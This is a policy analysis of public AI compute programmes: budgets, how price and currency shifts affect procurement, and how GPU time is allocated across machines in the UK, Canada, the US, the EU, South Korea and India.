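The case against this is that AI companies need independent scrutiny. Pilz and colleagues point out that academics have traditionally tested and criticised the AI that companies build. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost too much for a university, so academics use smaller models instead. Academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale AI models in 2012 and 10% in 2023, according to earlier research the paper cites. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in very large models, or only during their training, researchers with small machines may not find it.

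More chips would solve only part of this problem. Outsiders who want to test a company's finished model mainly need the company's permission and a modest amount of computing. Studying how such a model behaves during training takes far more computing, and the distance from the frontier matters for that work. Kaplan stresses algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because people discover better methods by running experiments.

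Few academic projects need that scale, and even an AIRR expanded twentyfold could support them only by giving one team a large part of the machine for weeks. Most other users would lose nothing if AIRR fell further behind the largest private systems, as long as it had enough capacity for their jobs.

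## What does a fixed budget buy as prices change?

A budget of £200 million a year can buy a different amount of computing each year. The amount depends on the share spent on hardware, how many dollars a pound buys (since sellers price most AI chips in dollars), and how much computing speed a dollar buys. Suppose chips give 30% more speed per dollar than a year ago, but the pound has lost 10% of its value against the dollar. The same spending on chips then buys only 17% more speed (1.3 × 0.9), so the weaker pound cancels almost half the improvement.

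General inflation reduces what the rest of the budget buys. At 3% a year, a £200 million payment in the fifth year covers only as much staff time and building work as £178 million did in the first. If these costs come out of the same budget as the chips, they gradually leave less money for hardware. Some governments avoid this by paying running costs from a separate budget. A rise in electricity prices then doesn't reduce how much hardware a ministry can buy, but the ministry could buy hardware that it later can't afford to run at full load.

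### Spending £1 billion at once or in five stages

Suppose a government has £1 billion to spend on computing capacity, and one unit costs £1 million in the first year. If it spends the whole budget that year, it gets 1,000 units. Over five years, these provide 5,000 capacity-years, where a capacity-year is one unit available for one year.

The government could instead spend £200 million at the start of each year. If the capacity that a pound buys grows 30% a year, the purchases look like this:

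| Year | Units bought | Years in use | Capacity-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 260 | 4 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 338 | 3 | 1,014 |
| 4 | 439 | 2 | 879 |
| 5 | 571 | 1 | 571 |
| Total | 1,809 | | 4,504 |

Buying in stages leaves the government with 81% more capacity after five years than buying everything at the start, but it gives researchers about 10% fewer capacity-years over that period. The last payment buys nearly three times as much capacity as the first, but researchers have those machines for only one of the five years.

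The result depends heavily on prices. Buying everything in the first year gives 1,000 units and 5,000 capacity-years whatever happens later.

| What happens to prices | Units after five staged purchases | Capacity-years from staged purchases |
|---|---|---|
| A pound buys 45% more each year | 2,404 | 5,525 |
| A pound buys 30% more each year | 1,809 | 4,504 |
| No change | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Prices rise 20% a year | 718 | 2,411 |

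Staged buying delivers more capacity-years than buying at once only if a pound buys at least 38% more each year. Epoch AI's estimate for chips bought up to 2025 is higher, at 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. But if prices rise 20% a year, staged buying delivers less than half as much as buying at once.

The government could also wait a year and then spend everything. With 30% annual improvement, that gives 1,300 units for four years, or 5,200 capacity-years, which is more than either of the other plans. Researchers would have no machine in the first year, though, and if prices didn't fall, the delay would reduce the total by 1,000 capacity-years. Waiting longer than a year gives less capacity, and a single purchase in the fourth year gives only 4,394 capacity-years.

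The example leaves out several things, some of which favour staged buying. It covers only the first five years, and most of the staged machines still have years of use left at that point. If every machine lasts five years, the staged purchases eventually provide about 9,000 capacity-years, spread over nine years. Staging also lets the government change supplier or stop buying if demand is weak. A thousand units bought on the first day may sit partly idle while researchers learn to use them.

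The example omits other factors that favour a single purchase. The largest machine in the staged plan has 571 units, so it can't run a job that needs 800 closely linked ones. Five purchases also require five tenders and perhaps five rounds of building work. The example also leaves out electricity, staff, exchange rates and bulk discounts, and assumes the price of a whole system falls as fast as the price of its chips.

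### AIRR's late spending

The UK government plans to spend more on AIRR each year. It expects to spend more than £300 million in 2029, close to a third of the roughly £1 billion it has committed to the expansion.

Suppose spending rises from £100 million in the first year to £300 million in the fifth, in steps of £50 million. If each pound buys 30% more capacity each year, the £1 billion buys 2,039 units by the end, 13% more than five equal payments would. But it delivers only 4,249 capacity-years, 15% fewer than spending it all in the first year. If prices instead rise 20% a year, it delivers about 1,850 capacity-years.

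AIRR's target is a computing speed on a single date, so it rewards late spending. A machine that opens in December 2029 counts towards the 420 AI exaFLOPS as much as one that opened in 2026, although researchers will have had four fewer years to use it. If prices keep falling, spending late is probably the cheapest way to reach the target, but it also makes the largest payments depend on 2029 prices.

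Much of the money will apparently go on a single system. In June 2026 the prime minister announced £750 million for an AIRR supercomputer that combines standard AI chips with newer designs specialised for inference. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which asks research organisations whether they could host it, divides the budget into three parts:

| Part | What it buys |
|---|---|
| £150 million | New inference hardware, through an "advance market commitment" |
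| £250 million | More specialised hardware for the second phase |
| £350 million | Hardware from established suppliers, plus the data centre and related infrastructure |

The first phase should open in early 2028 and draw up to 10 megawatts. The second should open in the financial year 2029/30 and bring the total to between 20 and 30 megawatts.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product before it is on the market. DSIT planned to award its commitment in the summer of 2026. In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (*British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). Price trends for existing chips are a poor guide to what this money will buy. If the companies deliver what they promised, the contracts will protect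 the government against a rise in the market price of AI chips. But because their products are new, the government has taken on more risk that the hardware will arrive late or perform worse than expected.

The £250 million is for a later purchase, so what it buys depends more on market prices. The £350 million has to pay for construction as well as chips, so ordinary inflation can also reduce what it buys.

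Spending all £350 million on computing systems would fall far short of AIRR's target at recent prices. Raffel estimates that each B200 in a complete system costs about US$70,000, or roughly £54,000. At that price, £350 million buys about 6,500 chips, or around 65 AI exaFLOPS counted the way the government counts Isambard-AI. The UK still has to add nearly 400. Even if chips gave three times as much speed for the money by the time of purchase, the budget would buy less than 200. Cambridge's newer machine, Zenith, and a planned AIRR cloud service will add some capacity, but meeting the target seems to depend heavily on the specialised hardware and on the precision at which the government rates it.

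Running costs, which DSIT may fund separately, could also be large. Electricity for 20 to 30 megawatts at full load would cost £35 million to £53 million a year at the 20p per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier for Isambard-AI. Over five years, that is about a quarter to a third of the build budget, before staff costs.

### Edinburgh's two budgets

Edinburgh has had two budgets for a similar machine, which allows a rare comparison. In its 2023 spring budget, the previous UK government announced £900 million of investment in computing, including a supercomputer able to perform 10^18 operations per second. In a notice to suppliers that year, UKRI estimated that the hardware would cost £296 million to £348 million excluding VAT, the UK's sales tax. It planned to spend £74 million to £103 million on a first phase, which would have a quarter of the final speed and be ready by December 2025, and £222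 million to £245 million on a second phase to complete the machine.

Labour cancelled the plan in 2024, although UKRI described it that September as "paused, not cancelled". The 2025 spending review provided up to £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh. A second notice, from UKRI (2025), put the hardware budget at £300 million to £330 million.

The two hardware budgets look almost the same, but the later one includes VAT. Without VAT, it is £250 million to £275 million, with a midpoint about 18% lower than in 2023. The expected speed hasn't fallen. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) still gives it as at least 10^18 operations per second, about fifty times the speed of the current national machine, ARCHER2.

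By these estimates, a pound bought about 23% more speed after two years, or 11% a year. That is much slower than the improvement in AI chips. One likely reason is that the Edinburgh machine also has to run 64-bit scientific simulations, while chip designers have concentrated on lower precision. The comparison is rough because both budgets are estimates and "at least" allows for a faster machine.

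The saving came with a delay for researchers. The first phase of the old plan would have given them a machine about twelve times as fast as ARCHER2 by the end of 2025, but they will now wait until 2028.

UKRI made its second estimate before most of the 2026 rise in memory prices, so the saving may have shrunk or vanished. The terms of the final contract are also unclear. In July 2026 UKRI decided that the purchase was exempt from the normal procurement rules on national security grounds. The amended notice (Cabinet Office, 2026) tells suppliers to disregard the earlier details, including the budget.

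The opening has slipped from 2027 to early 2028, but prices are probably not the main reason. The University of Edinburgh's *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project*, a £53.6 million building contract, is due to finish on 17 December 2027. Even if suppliers had the chips ready, the service would be unlikely to open before then.

The hardware, at £330 million with VAT, takes 44% of the £750 million. The building contract would take another 7% if it comes out of the same budget. That would leave nearly half of the money for other costs, such as electricity, staff and support over the machine's life. If hardware prices rise, ministers may be able to move money from these items to protect the machine's speed, but they would then have to find money for the running costs elsewhere.

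### South Korea's failed tenders

South Korea's sixth national supercomputer is the clearest case of a public machine that was delayed and became more expensive because of rising prices. In 2022 the government budgeted 292.9 billion won for the machine, which relies mainly on GPUs. It tried four times in 2023 to find a supplier and failed each time, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Supercomputer No.6 to Support AI Research, Operational in 2026*. The newspaper attributes the failures to the jump in GPU prices that followed the release of ChatGPT.

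In 2024 the science ministry raised the budget by 53% to 448.3 billion won, moved the planned opening from 2025 to 2026, and extended the project by 26 months, to February 2031. Over two years, the increase is about 24% a year, so the rising-price case in the £1 billion example is plausible. The ministry also made it easier for suppliers to get advance payments and bank loans, and combined construction and maintenance in one tender.

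The next attempt nearly failed too, because only one company bid at first. Asia Business Daily's *Supercom 6th Unit to Introduce 8,800 Latest NVIDIA GPUs* reports that two suppliers competed when the government reopened the bidding. Hewlett Packard Enterprise won with a price of 382.5 billion won, about $275 million, for a machine with 8,496 Nvidia GPUs.

The contract price was 15% below the new budget but 31% above the original 2022 budget. However, Evertiq's *KISTI begins construction of South Korea’s 6th national supercomputer* (2025) reports that the contract includes 78 billion won for five years of maintenance. Without maintenance, the price is only 4% above the original budget, so the true overrun depends on how much maintenance that budget covered.

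The hardware came to about $26,000 per GPU, half of what Isambard-AI cost per chip, although Isambard-AI's figure may include more of the site. The government may have got better chips for its money than it would have in 2023, but researchers had to wait for them, as in Edinburgh.

During the same shortage, South Korea's Institute for Basic Science bought H100s about 40% more cheaply, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBS Supports Space Research by Purchasing NVIDIA 'H100' 40% Cheaper*. The head of its computing centre said that companies around the world had bid because they knew the institute's research. Its order was much smaller, which may have made it easier to fill, but the contrast suggests that high prices weren't the only problem and that a contract's terms and prestige can also affect the price a lot.

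Examples of national machines that shrank because of prices are harder to find. Smaller buyers seem more exposed. The University of British Columbia's research computing centre, UBC ARC, warned in 2026 that some vendors were reducing specifications to deliver faster. Delivery times had grown from two or three weeks to as long as five months, which could make researchers miss their grant deadlines. A grant with a spending deadline can lose value through such delays even if prices stay the same.

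### LUMI-AI and the dollar

In September 2026 EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to build the EU's LUMI-AI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, using AMD's MI430X chips, at a signed price of €387.8 million, or $449.7 million (Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). EuroHPC and the group of organisations hosting the machine will each pay half, about €194 million.

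Those figures imply an exchange rate of about $1.16 to the euro. At $1.05, a system with the same dollar price would have cost €428 million, over 10% more. The actual difference would be smaller, since some of Bull's costs are in euros. Sharing the bill halves the effect on each funder, but two parties then have to agree to any increase.

There is no sign that prices made LUMI-AI smaller or delayed it. A signed contract usually moves the risk of later price rises from the buyer to the supplier, unless it lets the price change. EuroHPC also gives up any savings if chips become cheaper before Bull delivers the machine.

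### Renting at India's rates

A government that rents compute can benefit from falling prices without replacing any hardware. India signs up providers for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension, as CIO Insider reports. After a new bidding round, it asks earlier providers to match the new lowest prices. Between the first and second rounds, prices for similar GPU models fell by ₹4 to ₹1,234 an hour, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*.

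The prices that result don't always follow performance. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner* (2026) lists hourly rates as of 13 March 2026 for groups of chips, which work out per chip as follows:

| Chip | Rupees per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 136 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153 |
| AMD MI300X | 168 |
| Nvidia H100 NVL | 169 |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 251 |

The SXM version of the H100 is faster than the PCIe version but costs 39% less. The A100, from the previous generation, is much slower than the H100 SXM but only 11% cheaper. These price differences probably reflect which companies bid for each model. A fixed subsidy budget can buy much more computing power if officials steer users to the chips that perform best for their price.

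At 90 rupees to the dollar, ₹153 an hour is $1.70, well below the $2.00 to $2.70 that one-year H100 contracts cost on the world market that month. Isambard-AI cost roughly $52,000 per chip, which would rent an H100 SXM in India for about 30,600 hours, or three and a half years of continuous use. If an owned chip lasts five years, buying is cheaper only if researchers use it more than 70% of the time. At $2.35 an hour, the middle of the market range, the threshold falls to about 50%. Electricity and staff would raise both thresholds, because the rent includes them but an owner pays for them separately.

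Renting makes most sense for short, large jobs. Sarvam AI reportedly needed 4,096 H100s for six months. The project cost ₹2.47 billion, of which the government paid ₹987 million, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Buying that many chips at Isambard-AI's cost per chip would take about ₹19 billion, nearly eight times as much.

The size of the subsidy can matter more than the price. Outlook Business also reports that start-ups building foundation models (large general-purpose models) can get a 100% subsidy, while other work gets 40%. At ₹153 an hour, ₹1 billion supports 16.3 million GPU-hours at a 40% subsidy but only 6.5 million at 100%. A 20% rise in rents would reduce either figure by a sixth.

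India's system works less well when costs rise. Bidders in the fourth round complained that higher costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) B200 Pricing Cut in India's Latest AI Compute Tender Round* reports that import duties can add 25% to 30% to the cost of GPUs in India. If the official rate is too low, providers may stop bidding, as they did in South Korea, or keep their chips for customers who pay more. The government's plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance should reassure providers, but it could lock in 2026 prices just before rents fall.

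### What a donated dollar is worth

The US programme, NAIRR, avoids many of these risks because companies donate much of its computing. But the donors describe their gifts in ways that are hard to add up. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* values the company's gift at $30 million of "technology contributions" over two years. That package includes software licences as well as the $24 million of computing, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. OpenAI gave $1 million of access to its models, according to veda.ng. NSF gave no dollar value for the million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park.

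The amount of compute in a donation of cloud credits depends on the hourly price the donor charges against them. In the spring of 2024, an H100 cost about $3.90 an hour on demand and about $2.35 on a one-year contract. At the on-demand price, $20 million of credits would cover about 5.1 million hours. A programme with cash could have bought the same hours on contract for about $12 million. If researchers used only 80% of the credits, the gift would have replaced less than $10 million of public spending.

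Cash is also more flexible. NSF could spend it on support staff, storage or another supplier, while a cloud credit works only with the company that gave it. Software licences are even harder to value, because an extra copy costs the donor almost nothing and researchers may have had a free alternative. A gift can still be worth more than its price if it arrives quickly or comes with expert help, as Voltage Park's does.

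Price changes also affect how much compute a gift in dollars provides, but not a gift in hours. If the hourly price rises from $3.00 to $4.50, $20 million of credits buys 4.4 million hours instead of 6.7 million, while Voltage Park's gift remains one million hours. In mid-2025, those one million hours would have cost $2.5 million to $3 million on demand, or about $2 million on a one-year contract. They are equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for about a week.

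## How is shared computing time divided among users when the machines differ?

Most programmes award time in GPU-hours, but a GPU-hour provides more computation on a fast chip than on a slow one. This matters little to a group that spends a few weeks on one machine, but much more to a group with a year-long award if the operator replaces the chips or moves the project to another machine during that year.

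### From application to renewal

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which provides shared computing for the country's universities, divides it through an annual competition that follows the usual steps. Each group requests computing time and storage on a specific machine. The Alliance's technical staff check that the group's software will run on that machine and use many chips efficiently, and that the request is reasonable. More than 100 academic volunteers, in ten subject committees, score the research and how efficiently the group is likely to use the time. Groups with higher scores receive a larger part of what they requested.

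This takes months. For the 2026 awards, applications closed on 4 November 2025 and results were due in late March, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*. Some groups with an existing award can renew it by submitting a short progress report, which only the technical staff review, but they may get less than before.

A Canadian award is a target for average use over the year, so an award of ten GPU-years doesn't reserve ten GPUs. The scheduler (the program that decides which job runs next) gives higher priority to groups that have recently used less than their target. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* explains that recent use counts most, so a group that leaves its work until the last two months will probably miss its target. If the machine shuts down for a week of maintenance, groups don't get that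 time back.

British awards give users a set number of GPU-hours to use by a deadline. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a newcomer has three months to use 10,000 GPU-hours, and UKRI extends that only in exceptional circumstances. A group that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

Programmes often require a small trial before they release a large award. UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, which closed in January 2026, expected applicants to have already used a small trial award. If they hadn't, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until the project had shown it could work at scale.

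### Award sizes and waiting times

The table shows the main routes available in 2026. EuroHPC gives scientists time in node-hours. A node is one server, and in most EuroHPC machines it has four accelerators, so a node-hour usually equals four GPU-hours.

| Route | Size of award | Length | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | About 1 month |
| AIRR Rapid Access, for small firms | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | – |
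| AIRR open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |
| AIRR through Sovereign AI, for start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | – | – |
| NAIRR start-up project | Depends on the machine | Up to 3 months | 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research project | Depends on the machine | 12 months | Monthly review |
| EuroHPC Playground, for firms | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
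| EuroHPC Fast Lane, for firms | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, for firms | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | 2 weeks after the deadline |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after the deadline |
| EuroHPC Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after the deadline |
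| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after the deadline |

The UK government's roadmap divides AIRR's capacity into three tracks. One of these, general use, is for short projects from almost any field and now consists of Gateway and Rapid Access. One staff member lightly reviews each Gateway application, and UKRI awards time every fortnight. UKRI reserves Rapid Access for small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product.

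The mission-led track is for research in fields the UK government has chosen, such as fusion energy, materials and medicine. The government's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the first call of this kind, offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours per project. The government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, widened the range to between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The largest award would use 160 chips, or 3% of Isambard-AI, for a year. The call offered about 8 million GPU-hours in total, a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

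Applicants to the open access call each had to review up to five competing proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. UKRI arranged the reviewers in pools so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking. It then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier got computing time first, and a partial lottery could decide which middle-tier proposals got what was left. This process is quick and cheap to run, and the lottery avoids relying on reviewers to rank proposals of similar quality, which they can't do reliably.

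Firms also have to put in money. In industrial research, free computing can cover at most 70% of a small firm's project costs, so a firm that receives £70,000 worth of computing must fund at least £30,000 of other costs. Officials can also pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

The remaining track reserves capacity for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangers, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its share. The roadmap doesn't give a percentage for either, so other users can't tell how much is left for them. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for start-ups: strategic relevance to the UK, a plausible path to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing.

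NAIRR separates start-up projects, for testing code, from year-long research projects. The review times in the table come from Granted AI, a grant-search service. NAIRR requires at least two reviewers for each proposal (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). If the machine chosen for a good project doesn't have enough free time, NAIRR moves the project to another one, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That can be a big change, because the donated hardware ranges from ordinary Nvidia GPUs to Cerebras processors, each the size of a whole silicon wafer.

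EuroHPC decides fastest on applications from firms. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises access within two working days, first come, first served, after a check of eligibility and technical fit. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* allows four days for larger requests. Even a firm requesting 2.4 million GPU-hours waits about two weeks after a deadline, according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by the Czech national computing centre. Deadlines for these large awards fall twice a month.

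Scientists wait longer than companies for computing time. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives a wait of one month for AI projects and four to six months for the largest general awards, which have only two deadlines a year. A scientist who needs 80,000 GPU-hours through the Regular route could therefore wait much longer than a company that wants thirty times as much. Outside reviewers and a ranking committee assess scientific applications, while a small industry panel judges companies on innovation and impact.

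EuroHPC JU (2025) caps these industrial awards at 30% of its share of the machines' time. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, small AI companies get free access, and other firms pay for what they use.

### When the chips change

In October 2026, UKRI removed Dawn, which uses Intel chips, from the Gateway route and added Zenith, which AMD helped to build. The maximum award stayed at 10,000 GPU-hours. Newcomers can now use those hours on either Zenith or Isambard-AI, with no adjustment for the difference between their chips. The lack of adjustment probably does little harm in a three-month trial.

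Larger hardware changes can distort both awards and statistics. Suppose an operator replaces 3,000 A100s with 3,000 H100s, which are rated about three times as fast at 16 bits. Anyone whose award stays at 100,000 hours can do roughly three times as much work. If the operator buys only 1,000 H100s, total speed hardly changes, but the number of hours it can grant falls by two thirds, and a minister who looked only at GPU-hours would think the programme had shrunk.

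### Canada's Reference GPU Unit

Until 2024, the Alliance counted every GPU as equal. That year it introduced the Reference GPU Unit, or RGU, which gives each model of chip a fixed value:

RGU = 1.6 × (32-bit speed) + 1.6 × (16-bit speed) + 0.8 × (memory)

Each quantity is a multiple of the figure for an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. That chip scores 1 on all three and is therefore worth 4 RGUs. The number 4 was chosen for historical reasons and doesn't affect how chips compare.

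The weights are 40% for 32-bit speed, 40% for 16-bit speed, and 20% for memory. The Alliance chose them because about half of its users work mainly at 32 bits and half at 16, and many in both groups run short of memory.

| Chip | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory | RGUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 3.44 | 3.17 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| A100, 80 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| A100, 40 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
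| V100, 32 GB | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| V100, 16 GB | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| T4, 16 GB | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| P100, 12 GB | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

For the H100, the three parts are 5.5, 5.1 and 1.6, for a total of 12.2. An hour on an H100 therefore uses about three times as much of an award as an hour on the smaller A100.

The unit also gives users a reason to choose the chip that suits their work. An A100 counts as four times as many RGUs as a P100 but is only about twice as fast at 32 bits, so a group working at 32 bits gets about twice as much done with the same award on the P100. At 16 bits, the A100 is about 30 times as fast, so an AI group gets about 7.5 times as much done with the same award on the A100.

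Users are charged for what they stop others from using, whether or not they use it themselves. Each GPU comes with a set share of the server's CPU cores and main memory. A job that asks for one GPU and twice its normal share of main memory is charged for two GPUs, because it leaves the second GPU without enough memory to run anything.

The RGU's speed scores for the H100 match the ratio of Nvidia's peak ratings without sparsity (at 16 bits, 989 trillion operations per second against the A100's 312 trillion). The unit therefore has the same weakness as other peak figures, which may not reflect how fast real programs run. Particle physicists instead rate their processors by running real physics programs. The RGU also doesn't account for memory speed, the network between chips, or the 8-bit floating-point format, which the H100 supports and the A100 doesn't.

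Other programmes value similar chips differently. New Zealand's research computing provider charges 36 units for an A100-hour and 162 for an H100-hour, according to REANNZ's *What Is an Allocation?*. That makes an H100 worth 4.5 A100s, compared with about three in Canada. Empire AI in New York charges twice as much for an hour on its newer machine as for an hour on its older one, according to *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025). Those rates hold until the next machine starts work in about June 2027, so users know in advance when they might change.

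### Moving 100,000 hours from A100s to H100s

Suppose a Canadian group has an award of 100,000 hours on 40-gigabyte A100s, and the Alliance has to move it to a machine with H100s. The rule is to keep the number of RGUs the same. The award is worth 100,000 × 4.0 = 400,000 RGU-hours, and 400,000 ÷ 12.2 gives about 32,800 hours on H100s.

Whether that is a fair exchange depends on the job. The third column of the table shows how many hours the same work would take on the old A100s.

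| What limits the job | H100 compared with A100 | Work done, in A100-hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 3.44 times | 112,800 | +13% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 3.17 times | 103,900 | +4% |
| Speed of the chip's memory | 2.15 times | 70,600 | −29% |
| Amount of memory on the chip | 2 times | 65,600 | −34% |

The last row applies to a group that packs as many copies of a small simulation onto a chip as its memory allows. The H100 has twice the memory, so it holds twice as many copies, but each hour uses three times as much of the group's award. To do as much work as before, the group would need 50,000 H100-hours, or 610,000 RGU-hours, which is about 50% more than its award.

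Memory speed limits a group whose large model answers one user at a time. Nvidia rates the smaller A100's memory at about 1.56 terabytes a second and the H100's at 3.35. Because the RGU doesn't include memory speed, such a group loses 29% of its computing, and the accounts don't show the loss.

The loss is greater for a group that starts with 80-gigabyte A100s. Its 100,000 hours convert to 480,000 RGU-hours, or 39,300 hours on H100s. The H100 has no more memory than the A100 it replaces, so the group would get 61% less done on a job limited only by memory capacity.

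Real speeds can also make the exchange a loss for jobs that depend on arithmetic. If the group's code ran its A100s at half their peak speed, or 1.56 × 10^14 operations per second, an H100 sustaining its usual 4 × 10^14 would be only 2.6 times as fast. The group would lose about 16% instead of gaining 4%.

Small jobs may benefit because the Alliance can divide an H100 into slices. The smallest slice has 10 gigabytes of memory and counts as 1.7 RGUs, so the same award covers 235,000 hours on slices of this size. A job that fits in 10 gigabytes and never used more than about 45% of an A100's speed could run for more than twice as many hours as before.

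How fast a job uses up its allocation also depends on how much of the server's ordinary memory it needs. A job that needs one GPU and 250 gigabytes of ordinary memory uses about 8 RGU-hours for each hour it runs on Narval, the Alliance's A100 machine. It uses 12.2 on Fir, which has H100s and plenty of memory, and about 24.5 on Rorqual, which has H100s and half as much memory. The 400,000 RGU-hours would last about 50,000 hours on Narval, 33,000 on Fir and 16,000 on Rorqual. So for a group running such jobs, which H100 machine it uses affects how long the allocation lasts more than the move from A100s to H100s does.

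Raw hours would still not be a better unit, because they would have tripled the award for most users at other people's expense. The formula is about right on average, and the individual errors seem small enough for technical staff to correct if they know what limits each job.

### Credits in the United States

ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares out time on American university supercomputers, gives researchers credits to exchange for time on the machines they choose. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists three levels of award, capped at 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits. Larger projects compete once a year for time on named machines.

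An ACCESS credit is worth roughly one hour on one ordinary processor core, or one gigabyte of storage. Each machine has a fixed exchange rate, and a GPU-hour takes more credits than a core-hour, as ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains. According to ACCESS's policies, the centre that runs the machine sets the rate.

Jetstream2, a research cloud, charges one credit for each core-hour on its ordinary servers and two on those with GPUs. A virtual machine with a GPU and 32 cores uses 64 credits an hour, so 400,000 credits would run it for 6,250 hours. ACCESS hands out half of the credits at the start, enough for 3,125 hours, and the rest after a progress report. Jetstream2 still charges 75% of the normal rate while the virtual machine is suspended.

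A group can always turn unused time back into credits, according to the Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, the notes of a team working with sky survey data. The team once asked for 5,000 GPU-hours on the Expanse supercomputer to process about 56 million records of how objects' brightness changes. At a quarter of a second per record, the processing would take about 3,900 hours, but the team asked for more partly because some of the data needed extra memory.

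To move between machines, a group converts its remaining hours into credits at one centre's rate and exchanges the credits for hours at the other's. At invented rates of 60 credits per A100-hour and 150 per H100-hour, 100,000 A100-hours would become 40,000 H100-hours. The calculation is the same as in Canada, but the rates don't come from a common formula. Each centre can base its rate on its own costs or how busy it is, and two centres may set different rates for the same chip.

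Credits are also less certain than an award on a named machine. A centre can change or refuse an exchange if the machine doesn't suit the work or is too busy, so a group may hold credits that it can't use where it wants to. Credits depend on ACCESS continuing to exist, and the agenda of its *RP Forum Meeting* (2026) includes the questions of whether the centres are ready for April 2027 and what happens if the project ends without a successor.

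### How much of the demand do programmes meet?

Canada publishes the clearest figures. An RGU-year is one RGU for a year, so an H100 running all year provides 12.2 of them.

| Year | Capacity (RGU-years) | Requested | Awarded | Share of requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,164 | 23,990 | 5,022 | 21% |
| 2025 | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

New machines tripled the capacity in a year, but requests nearly doubled, so the share of GPU requests granted rose by only ten percentage points. In 2022, when the Digital Research Alliance of Canada still counted all GPUs alike, it granted 24%, according to its *2022 resource allocations competition results*. Ordinary processors are much easier to get. The Alliance granted 84% of requests for them in 2025, up from 43% the year before.

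The 31% figure probably exaggerates the shortage. The Alliance reports that most applicants request more GPU time than they need and then use less than they receive, because they find their needs hard to estimate. Applicants who expect to receive a third of what they request also have a reason to ask for three times what they need. The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity. If it had awarded all of it, it would have met 44% of the requested GPU time. Researchers without awards can also run jobs when the machines have room.

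The 13,673 RGU-years are a modest total for a whole country, equal to about 1,120 H100s running for a year, or roughly a fifth of the number of chips in Isambard-AI. The Alliance values an RGU-year at C$1,167, including the cost of buying and running the machines. That is C$1.63 (about US$1.14) per H100-hour, less than the hourly price under a one-year rental contract in 2025.

In Britain, the best evidence of demand comes from start-ups. In its first three months, the Sovereign AI track received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the track's capacity, but the announcement doesn't give the new capacity in hours. The time is free and applicants can each request up to a million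 hours, so the requests show strong interest but not how much computing the firms would pay for.

### A few large projects or many small ones?

The UK government wants to concentrate AIRR's capacity rather than spread it thinly. Its roadmap criticises earlier British programmes for focusing more on keeping machines full than on results. Two of its principles for AIRR are "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone may apply, but officials will favour ambitious projects with credible plans.

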